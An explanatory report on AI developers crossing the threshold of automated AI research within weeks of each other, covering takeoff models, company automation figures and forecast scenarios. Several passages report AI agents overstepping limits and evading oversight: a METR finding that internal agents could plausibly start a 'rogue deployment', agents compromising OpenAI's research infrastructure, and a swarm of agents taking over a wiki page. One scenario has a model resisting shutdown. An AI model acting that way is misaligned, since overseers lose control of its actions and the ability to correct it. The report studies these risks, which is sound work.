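# Near-ties among AI developers at the threshold of automated AI research

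## What is a near-tie, and why does it matter at this threshold?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems already use them to help build the next ones, and several want to hand nearly all of that work to AI. The automation threshold is the point at which AI systems can do essentially all AI research and development (R&D) without human researchers. In a near-tie, two or more developers, which may be companies or states, cross that threshold within weeks or months of one another. The gap between two developers is the calendar time between the first reaching a capability and the second reaching it.

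A gap of a few months between competitors would be unremarkable in most industries, but it is worth studying in AI because of a possible "intelligence explosion." The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set one off and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now covers any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Good was writing about a single first machine. If several developers automate their research at about the same time, all of them could undergo an intelligence explosion at once, which is called a parallel takeoff. Hyperdimensional's 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the major American AI companies automating their research side by side, which may be the beginning of a parallel takeoff. It predicts that each company's effective workforce will grow from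 a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

### Crossing the threshold takes time

Forecasters usually mark the approach to the threshold with milestones. An early one is the automated coder. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, defines it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People still decide what to try at that stage. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes it as a system that matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from their results, and so makes human researchers obsolete. The automation threshold lies roughly there. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set a similar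 bar in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), requiring AI that could substitute for any remote R&D worker at a leading AI company.

The threshold will probably be less sharp than these definitions suggest. A 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three stages by considering what would happen to research progress if the people left. At "adequacy", AI systems could just barely keep research moving on their own. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing all the people would. At "supremacy", research would go faster without the people. The author guesses that adequacy is at most a couple of years off, that parity might take another couple of years, and that supremacy would follow within a year of parity. Nobody is likely to notice adequacy when it arrives, because no company would hand its research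 to systems that can only just manage it.

Crossing the threshold is also drawn out because AI takes over some research tasks before others. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder. Software and hardware engineering are at the bottom, followed by running experiments, then proposing them, and finally setting the direction of a whole research programme. They warn that clear evidence about the top of the ladder may appear only shortly before full automation. Two developers could therefore be level when they reach the automated coder but some way apart by the time either has automated research direction, and outsiders could see little of that gap.

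Whether a gap between developers counts as a near-tie depends heavily on how long the whole passage takes. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave a 30 percent chance that getting from the automated coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three. A 2026 revision by the AI Futures Project accounted for the training a developer must do before it can benefit from better software, which lowered the odds of the very fastest takeoffs. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a scenario in which it takes 18 months to get from the automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower were three months behind, both developers would be in that passage at the same time for 15 months. If the passage took only three months, the leader would finish as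 the follower began, and the same gap would hardly count as a near-tie.

### The feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of why progress might speed up. Its 22 authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper concentrates on software (algorithms, data, code and training methods) because a developer can use a software improvement almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

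The loop starts with a larger workforce, because once AI systems can do expert research, a developer can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) that the hardware can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces on up to a day's worth of research work. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's. Even the low end, two million, is far more than the thousands of researchers that the leading companies employ.

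This workforce then finds better software, which lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, who then look for the next improvement. This cycle can repeat without new hardware.

Whether each turn of the loop comes faster than the one before depends on a tug-of-war. Every improvement adds to the research workforce, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones behind. A quantity called the returns to research effort, written r, captures the balance once automation is complete:

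- If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding ideas wins, and progress fades over time.
- If r equals 1, the two forces cancel and progress continues at a steady rate.
- If r is above 1, the growing workforce wins, and progress accelerates for as long as r stays there.

In the underlying model, A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. Software improves at the rate dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, AI systems do the research, so E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r.

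Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the figures behind these estimates (λ of 1.40, β of 1.01) and calculate that each doubling of software quality would take about 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, nine would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is now, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

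These estimates are uncertain, as the paper makes clear. The 90 percent intervals are wide (one runs from 0.38 to 2.71), and only one of the three is entirely above 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates leave out gains from work done after a model's main training run, which would make it higher.

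Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could slow or stop the loop. The first is diminishing returns, which r is meant to measure. The second is limited computing power and data. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Third, some tasks may prove hard to automate and hold up everything else. Fourth, some steps take time, above all training runs, which can last three months or more. A gap of a few weeks between near-tied developers is shorter than a run of that length, so which developer is ahead on a given day might depend on whose run finished most recently.

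Experts have not settled whether the loop will overcome these frictions. In the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, some participants expected rapid progress to very advanced systems and others expected an earlier plateau, and each camp could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading companies, but 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. If the sceptics are right, a near-tie would probably be a fairly ordinary episode of commercial competition, and the order of arrival would matter much less.

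### A month can be worth ten

If developer B reaches every capability exactly one month after developer A, then at today's pace A's advantage is one month of today's progress. If research at both developers ran ten times faster and B stayed one month behind, the difference in capability would be ten times larger, because A would make ten months of today's progress in that month.

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR, has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, ten months of progress brings a roughly tenfold increase. But a follower can close a gap that large quickly if its own progress is fast enough. If A stopped work with an advantage equal to ten months of today's progress, B would need ten months to catch up at today's pace but only one month at ten times that pace.

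Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, illustrates this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between them grows all the way up, but if the second car started three seconds behind, it is still three seconds behind at the top.

Gan's scenario allows the same comparison with numbers. It measures capability on an index from 0, at the automated coder, to 1, at AI that outdoes human scientists in all areas. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Suppose a rival follows an identical path but stays three months behind throughout. By the model's equations, the rival trails by about 4 percent of the index when the leader is three months in, and by half the index when the leader finishes.

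Gan also tracks a third quantity, catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead. This can be longer than the gap. In Gan's baseline, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has halted, because about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the follower catches up. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario and derived the 81 percent from them, so none of the three figures measures a real pair of rivals.

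Researchers disagree about whether acceleration widens leads. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose proponents expect any difference in capability to grow ever faster after automation, until even a small lead becomes insurmountable. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) also thought that a leader could keep or extend its lead, but in his later review he concluded that leads in calendar time shrink as progress speeds up if the leader produces only a small share of that progress.

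### Companies, states and open-weight followers

When two companies in the same country are nearly tied, their government has authority over both. It can demand information from each, set common rules for how fast they scale up automated research, and enforce those rules in its own courts. But Chan and colleagues point out that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one.

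Rival states have no such authority over them, so any limits must come from agreement, and each side has to be convinced that the other is complying. States also have armed forces and intelligence services, so an advantage in AI capability can become a military advantage. Chan and colleagues think a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one.

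A different kind of near-tie arises when the follower releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If such a developer trails the closed companies by a few months and then releases a system that can automate AI research, the near-tie expands from two or three parties to include anyone with enough computing hardware to run it. A pact among the leading companies would not bind the newcomers.

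Followers can also use the models that leaders sell. Whitfill imagines OpenAI using each model to train the next, up to a GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train a ninth model and take the lead without paying to develop the models in between. Leaders could prevent this by keeping their best systems to themselves, and 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use at companies or governments. That would slow followers and make it harder for outsiders to tell how close the race was.

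### Balance or escalation

Some people find a near-tie reassuring. If several developers cross the threshold together, perhaps none of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The result might instead be a multipolar outcome, in which several actors hold comparable power for a long time. Kokotajlo, who argues against this position, fairly summarises it as the view that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the frontrunner, and that coalitions will form to offset its advantage. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields that favour defence could make relations between states more stable.

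Others expect a near-tie to make things worse. When a month of research achieves what used to take ten, a state that is level with its rival today may fear being far behind within a few months. That gives it a motive for a preventive attack, made now because it expects to be weaker later. Chan and colleagues write that the prospect of a decisive military lead could push rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Secrecy would add to the danger. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research inside companies speeds up enormously but has few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside. In that case, neither side could be sure how close the race was.

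Much of the disagreement is about what a developer could do with a lead of a few weeks. An attack, a sabotage campaign or a new weapon takes time to prepare even with very capable AI, and a close rival may have matched the capability by the time it is ready. A rough balance could hold if a few weeks is too short to exploit, because being second would then do little harm. If it is long enough, being second even briefly could be dangerous, which gives both sides reason to move early.

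## How near to the threshold are the leading developers, and how far apart?

By the autumn of 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had claimed to have reached the automation threshold, but AI was doing far more of the research at both companies than at the start of the year. The figures both companies published in September show roughly how much progress each has made, but they measure different things, so they are a poor guide to the gap between the two.

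### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic reported that its Claude models were leading about 26 percent of its AI R&D in August 2026. Chan and colleagues put the same measure at 1 percent in March. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, similar to the automation levels for self-driving cars. The scale runs from tasks in which AI plays no part to tasks it does with no human involvement. AI "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level prompt while a person only supervises. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

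To build the index, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 R&D tasks from a sample of its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Anthropic's model was therefore rating its own contribution, which is a good reason for an outside check.

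Humans supervise little of this work. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. Its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers, as IT之家 reports. The researchers who assign the tasks also see the results, but people cannot follow most of what the agents do.

Claude leads about a quarter of the work, but that does not put it a quarter of the way to the threshold. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). METR assessed the actual acceleration at Anthropic in November. Its main finding, as summarised in the blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between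 March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. The speed-up can exceed 1.35 times because AI also helps with the tasks that people still lead.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

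OpenAI also reported that its research organisation now gets 3.1 "agent-workdays" of effort for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, summed across all agents running in parallel. One agent running day and night for each researcher would produce almost the same number, so the figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Because it measures only running time, it also doesn't show how much the agents achieved.

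OpenAI's data show that, over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. On the ladder that Toner and colleagues describe, AI has taken over much of the engineering at the bottom but little of the direction-setting at the top. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve, though the staff may need hours or days.

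Estimates of the time remaining are all extrapolations that depend on the trend continuing into the tasks that have so far been hardest to automate, where there is little evidence either way. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is for a researcher that works under human supervision, so the company could meet it some time before crossing the automation threshold. Chan and colleagues cite tentative trends that would have AI completing months-long AI R&D projects by mid-2028. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people, less than a year away.

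### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, Google says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, though "to different degrees depending on the task". This suggests that AI is as widespread at Google as at its rivals, but the statement gives no figure to compare with Anthropic's 26 percent. Elon Musk was similarly vague about xAI's Grok models in March, when he said humans were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

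METR has come closest to examining several of these companies together. For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used the models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR studied whether agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes, and concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

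The exercise shows that rival companies will open their internal systems to the same outside assessor, which would be necessary to measure the gap between them directly. But it is already old as evidence on the race in late 2026, because the assessment window closed on 16 March, when Claude was leading about 1 percent of Anthropic's R&D.

Chinese developers also aim to automate AI research. Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told the state-backed Zhongguancun Forum in March that she expected "self-evolution" to be the field's main trend for the coming year. She said developers could already see an "implementable and actionable path" to it, according to Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*. Her remarks do not establish how much of Xiaomi's research was being done by AI.

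As of December 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. This is a rough estimate based on released models. The gap in research automation could be larger or smaller, because a developer can keep its strongest systems for its own researchers.

### Why nobody can rank them yet

Anthropic's headline number is a share of tasks, OpenAI's is a ratio of working hours, and the "research intern" is a claim about the length and difficulty of tasks. No formula converts one into another. A company could double its agent-hours by putting twice as many agents on the same problem, without getting closer to the threshold. Its share of AI-led tasks could also rise because staff started giving agents many small jobs that nobody had done before.

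OpenAI's and Anthropic's results can't be compared directly because the companies used different measures. Both borrowed from Epoch AI, but Anthropic used Epoch's scale of autonomy, while OpenAI used Epoch's classification of the kinds of work in AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude leads a quarter of its R&D. OpenAI's intern can do some tasks that would take a person days, but people intervene in many of its shorter tasks, and Anthropic might class a task like that as collaboration rather than as led by AI. Outsiders could learn much more if each company also published the other's measure.

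The companies also disagree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. According to ABC News, some include any use of AI feedback to improve a model, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the outlet that a modest version has been going on for years, since developers already use each generation of models to write code for the next. Two companies at the same stage could therefore describe their progress very differently.

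Each developer also decides what to publish. Toner and colleagues found that the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures are prototypes and that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification. It plans to give outside assessors access similar to what its internal risk team has.

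Outside review can cast doubt on a developer's own risk assessment. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating R&D was very low. METR read the report along with non-public material and judged, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on evidence that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had failed to disclose the takeover.

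Unreleased models are the largest unknown, because a real lead might not show at all in public products. Perrigo (2026) writes in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* that an October report offered a rare look at how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI.

Even good figures go out of date quickly, because a developer's pace can change within days. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and restricted the model to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in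 the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59 percent, but increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

Developers in a very close near-tie are about two weeks apart, so a single security incident could decide which one crosses the threshold first. Total computing power for the workloads OpenAI analysed barely changed in the week after the August restrictions, so an observer who saw only that total would have missed the interruption to the company's most advanced model.

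### Several announcements in one month

OpenAI published its figures on 6 September, and Anthropic released its index less than two weeks later. The two companies may have reached a similar stage at the same time, but the announcements might have coincided for other reasons.

OpenAI had promised a year in advance to have an automated research intern by September 2026. It judged by its own measurements whether it had succeeded, and it had an interest in keeping the promise, so the timing is weak evidence about when the capability arrived. OpenAI's system might have met the definition in July, or it might not meet a stricter one until 2027.

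Publicity probably played a part too. OpenAI released its figures on the same day as an essay on recursive self-improvement by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the programmer Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that it was apparently "RSI day at OpenAI". The company later reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what businesses can gain from more capable AI. Anthropic, by contrast, said it wanted the public and governments to see how fast AI development was moving, and it encouraged competitors to share similar numbers. Several AI leaders had called for a slowdown the weekend before, and evidence of rapid automation would have strengthened their case.

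These motives can explain why the numbers came out in September, but not easily explain the trends in the months before. Agent use at OpenAI went from less than the human total before June to about three times that total by mid-August. Anthropic's share of AI-led work rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August, and METR's outside assessment supports a substantial speed-up there. Research work very likely changed at both companies within the same half-year. The gap between them could be two weeks or several months, because the published figures don't give dates for the same milestone at both companies.

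### How a near-tie would show

The most useful evidence would be a single measure applied the same way to at least two developers every month. Suppose the share of AI-led work followed the same S-shaped curve everywhere, and that Anthropic's figures for March and August both lay on it. In August, when Anthropic scored 26 percent, a rival one month behind would have scored about 15 percent, and a rival three months behind about 4 percent. Nobody knows whether the real curve has this shape. But while the share is climbing this steeply, even a fairly crude common index could distinguish a gap of weeks from a gap of about three months.

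The share of AI-led work will become a less useful measure as it approaches 100%, because a few difficult tasks may hold up everything else. Observers would then look for signs that people were no longer necessary, such as staff rarely intervening in tasks that last several days, agents producing research plans as well as code, and Anthropic's index beginning to record fully autonomous work. The clearest sign of a near-tie would be these changes appearing at two developers within the same few months. If they appeared at only one, that would suggest a wider gap, provided that its rivals reported just as openly.

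Speed needs to be measured separately, because a developer could automate nearly everything and still be held back by experiments or training runs. METR has estimated a doubling at Anthropic, and similar estimates should be made for OpenAI, Google and other developers. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of research contributions that come from AI, along with gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning reductions in the computing power a developer needs to reach the same result. They would also like companies to report how they divide R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal use or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

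Assessors would also need to know when each developer first used a new model for its own research, since release dates can come much later. The reports would also have to arrive quickly. Anthropic published its August figure in mid-September, based partly on a sample of work from July. With that delay, two developers two weeks apart could both cross the threshold before outsiders saw the first one's numbers.

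## How often do forecasts depict a near-tie?

Nobody outside the leading companies can yet measure the gap between them, so forecasters writing about the automation threshold usually choose its size. The best-known scenario of 2025 gave a single American company a clear lead. Its authors now expect a closer race, and their group has published a follow-up in which three American companies are a month apart.

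The table compares eight stories from four publications. The oldest publication, *Situational Awareness*, is a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, which follows an intelligence explosion at a fictional company, OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, retells that story with closer rivals. The other five come from *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank.

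| Forecast | Date | Developers near the threshold | Gap between companies | Gap between the US and China | Input or result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | A merged US project and China | US companies expected to merge | A month or two, or a year or two, depending on US security | Depends on policy; not modelled |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | One US leader, several US followers, one Chinese developer | 3 to 9 months | 6 months in mid-2026, 2 months in August 2027 | Input, changed by a theft in the story |
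| AI Futures Project | January 2026 | Three US, one Chinese | 1 month | More than 6 months in early 2027 | Input |
| CFG, Plateau | Starts mid-2025 | None | 4 months in one ending | Not stated | Input |
| CFG, Big AI | Starts mid-2025 | None, though three US companies are level | Almost none among the top three | More than a year by early 2027 | Input |
| CFG, Diplomacy | Starts mid-2025 | Several US and Chinese | Not stated | Not stated | Input |
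| CFG, Arms race | Starts mid-2025 | A joint US project and a Chinese consortium | US companies pool their work | None in June 2027, then a small US lead | Input, changed by a theft in the story |
| CFG, Take-off | Starts mid-2025 | One US, one Chinese | Domestic rivals fall behind | Major releases 2 months apart | Input |

On a generous count, four of the eight stories contain a near-tie at or close to the threshold: AI 2027, Veld's scenario, Arms race and Take-off. Plateau and Big AI have close competition but never reach the threshold, because people still have to direct the research. Diplomacy reaches or nearly reaches the threshold but does not specify how far apart the developers are.

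Aschenbrenner's essays are now mainly of historical interest. He treated the race as one between countries and expected the American government to bring the leading companies into a single national project. He argued that a lead over China of a year or two would leave time to deal with safety problems, but that there would be little time if the lead were only a month or two.

### Where the assumed gaps come from

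Kokotajlo and his co-authors invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and simply state that they imagine its competitors to be three to nine months behind. The competitors get little attention after that. In July 2027 they release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them roughly six months behind. At least five of them are American. In one of the story's two endings, as a comment quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* points out, the president effectively shuts down the projects of the top five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

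AI 2027 explains the gap with China more fully. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026 because China has only about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the trained parameters) of OpenBrain's best model, and by August DeepCent is two months behind. So the story depicts a near-tie between two states as well as the single leader people remember it for.

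Two months is a long time at that point in the story because OpenBrain's AI systems are speeding up its algorithmic research 10-fold in June and 25-fold in August. At those rates, two months of work equals between 20 and 50 months of research by people alone. DeepCent's speed-up in August is only 10-fold, so its leaders expect the gap to grow.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained why the scenario has a single leader. When the group started writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, so they predicted by default that it would stay ahead. The race looked closer by publication, but changing the number of leaders would have meant rewriting the whole scenario. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the group could have predicted this. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using much more computing power before anyone else did, so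 the lead was likely to shrink once several companies had comparable amounts.

Veld's scenario makes that change deliberately. OpenBrain's two strong American competitors start 2027 one month behind. Veld calls the closer race one of his two main "independent variables", the other being that OpenBrain's misaligned model resists being shut down. He keeps AI 2027's dates so that readers can see what the changes do. Because he changes two things at once, readers can't attribute every difference in the outcome to the smaller gap.

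CFG built its scenarios around whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI. CFG therefore chose the amount of competition when it designed the scenarios. In the Take-off scenario, an American company called FrontierAI and a Chinese one called UnboundAI pull away from their domestic rivals, and by the summer of 2028 both have almost fully automated their research.

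Take-off also shows that release dates can mislead. In late 2027 FrontierAI releases an open-weight model that is already five months out of date, while keeping its better systems for itself. UnboundAI releases competing models two days later, so a reader of the news would wrongly conclude that the two companies were level.

Real events offer a rough check on these assumptions. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the head of its frontier red team, Logan Graham, estimated that competitors could develop similar capabilities within six to eighteen months, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). That range is closer to AI 2027's three to nine months than to Veld's one month. OpenAI found early evidence of critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model in August, about four months after Anthropic's announcement. The two companies may not have been looking at the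 same level of ability, and neither date shows when the capability first appeared, but the four-month gap is some reason to think Graham's range was too long.

FutureSearch's forecasters, who contributed their own timeline to the AI 2027 project, noted that they had heard little from China over the previous year. They took this as evidence against China having a major role, but allowed that Chinese work might just not be publicly known.

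### What takeoff models leave out

The AI 2027 scenario takes its account of how fast progress goes after the first milestone from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). They start from a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding work of the best human engineer, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. For each step from there to superintelligence, they estimate how long people would need without AI help, and then how much AI would speed them up.

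For example, the first step is from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. The forecasters give a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already good enough, and otherwise estimate that the step would take people about four years without AI help. They expect AI to make research five times faster at the start of the step and 25 times faster at the end. Four years of work would take almost ten months at the lower speed and about two months at the higher one. Their simulation, which raises the speed gradually, gives a median of 0.3 years, or a little under four months. Four outside forecasters gave a combined median of 0.55 years.

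If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median dates are July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, November for an AI researcher vastly better than any person, and April 2028 for superintelligence. A follower on the same path but three months behind would reach the superhuman coder in June, shortly before the leader has a superhuman researcher. A follower nine months behind would reach it in December, when the leader's AI researchers are already far beyond human ability. The range of lags that AI 2027 assumes therefore includes both a close race and one that is nearly over before the follower has a superhuman coder.

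The forecast itself models only one developer. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the speed-up by comparing the leading project with and without AI, and they hold its computing power for training fixed. So the forecast can't show a follower learning from the leader, or a leader extending its lead by acquiring its rivals' chips. AI 2027 includes a plan of that kind, in which the US government would seize the trailing companies' data centres and raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

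The AI Futures Model, which replaced this forecast in December 2025, allows computing power to grow and treats coding separately from research taste. Lifland said on AXRP that in the model's central loop, better software speeds up the search for further software improvements, but much of the gain comes from AI with better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

This loop doesn't include a second developer either. To estimate the gap between two companies, a forecaster would have to run the model once for each, with different amounts of computing power and different starting points, and then decide how many of the leader's ideas reach the follower. The estimate would depend heavily on that last number. In Gan's scenario, which includes a follower, most of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader.

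Under the model, companies that tie at the automated coder could still separate later through differences in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments. Lifland recalled that even unlimited coding labour would speed up software research only about 15-fold, because experiments and the choice of which to run would hold it back. A very fast takeoff would therefore have to come mostly from research taste. Lifland said that hardly anyone had publicly studied how fast AI improves at choosing experiments.

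His estimates of the time between milestones are also longer than those behind AI 2027. He told AXRP that his median for getting from the automated coder to superintelligence was two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than ten. A nine-month gap is a little over a third of two years, and a one-month gap is about 4 percent. If the transition took two years, every follower in AI 2027 would begin its own takeoff well before the leader finished, so the same assumed gaps would produce a parallel takeoff.

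In April 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its dates but added nothing new about the order of arrival. Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Part of Kokotajlo's change came from reducing the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from those that take a person three years to those that take one. Such revisions are much larger than the gaps in the table, but they would bring every developer's date forward together. So a forecaster could be wrong by two years about when the threshold arrives and still be right that two companies will cross it a month apart.

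### Comparing the gap with the length of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the underlying argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he compared how long a takeoff lasts with how far apart competing projects usually are. If a takeoff is over in hours, days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects could be taking off at once, and none might ever get far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of intermediate length could lead to either outcome.

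Suppose developer A begins its takeoff on 1 January and developer B begins two months later, on 1 March. If a takeoff lasts six months, A finishes on 1 July and B on 1 September, so their takeoffs overlap for four months. If a takeoff lasts two weeks, A finishes on 15 January and is the only developer with superintelligent AI for about six weeks before B begins. The two-month gap therefore produces a parallel takeoff only in the six-month case.

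This result depends on which milestone counts as the start of the takeoff. In AI 2027, the leader takes nine months to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, but only about four months from the superhuman AI researcher, which is closer to the automation threshold. A follower six months behind would reach the first milestone three months before the leader reached superintelligence, but would reach the second only afterward.

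Overlapping takeoffs also don't make developers equal. Lifland regards a two-month lead during a fast takeoff as very large, even though both developers would be in the middle of their takeoffs. The comparison also treats the gap as fixed, whereas Lifland tentatively thinks the leader's advantage could compound. Better AI gets more value out of each chip, so the leader might be able to buy chips from weaker rivals, and a government might use only its favourite company's systems. A theft like the one in AI 2027 would instead narrow the gap. Bostrom's argument probably still holds for a gap of a few weeks and a takeoff of a year or more. It is much less reliable when the gap and the takeoff are similar in length, as they are in much of AI 2027's range.

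### Why a count of scenarios is not a probability

Four of the eight stories depict a near-tie, but this doesn't mean that the chance of one is 50 percent. CFG chose its scenarios partly for variety, so that policymakers could test their plans against different futures. It could have added three more decentralised scenarios without such a future being any more likely.

The stories aren't independent either. Veld's scenario starts from AI 2027, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped him with it. CFG also thanks them for their input, though it notes that this does not imply their endorsement. If their views about the race were wrong in 2025, the mistake could appear in seven of the eight stories.

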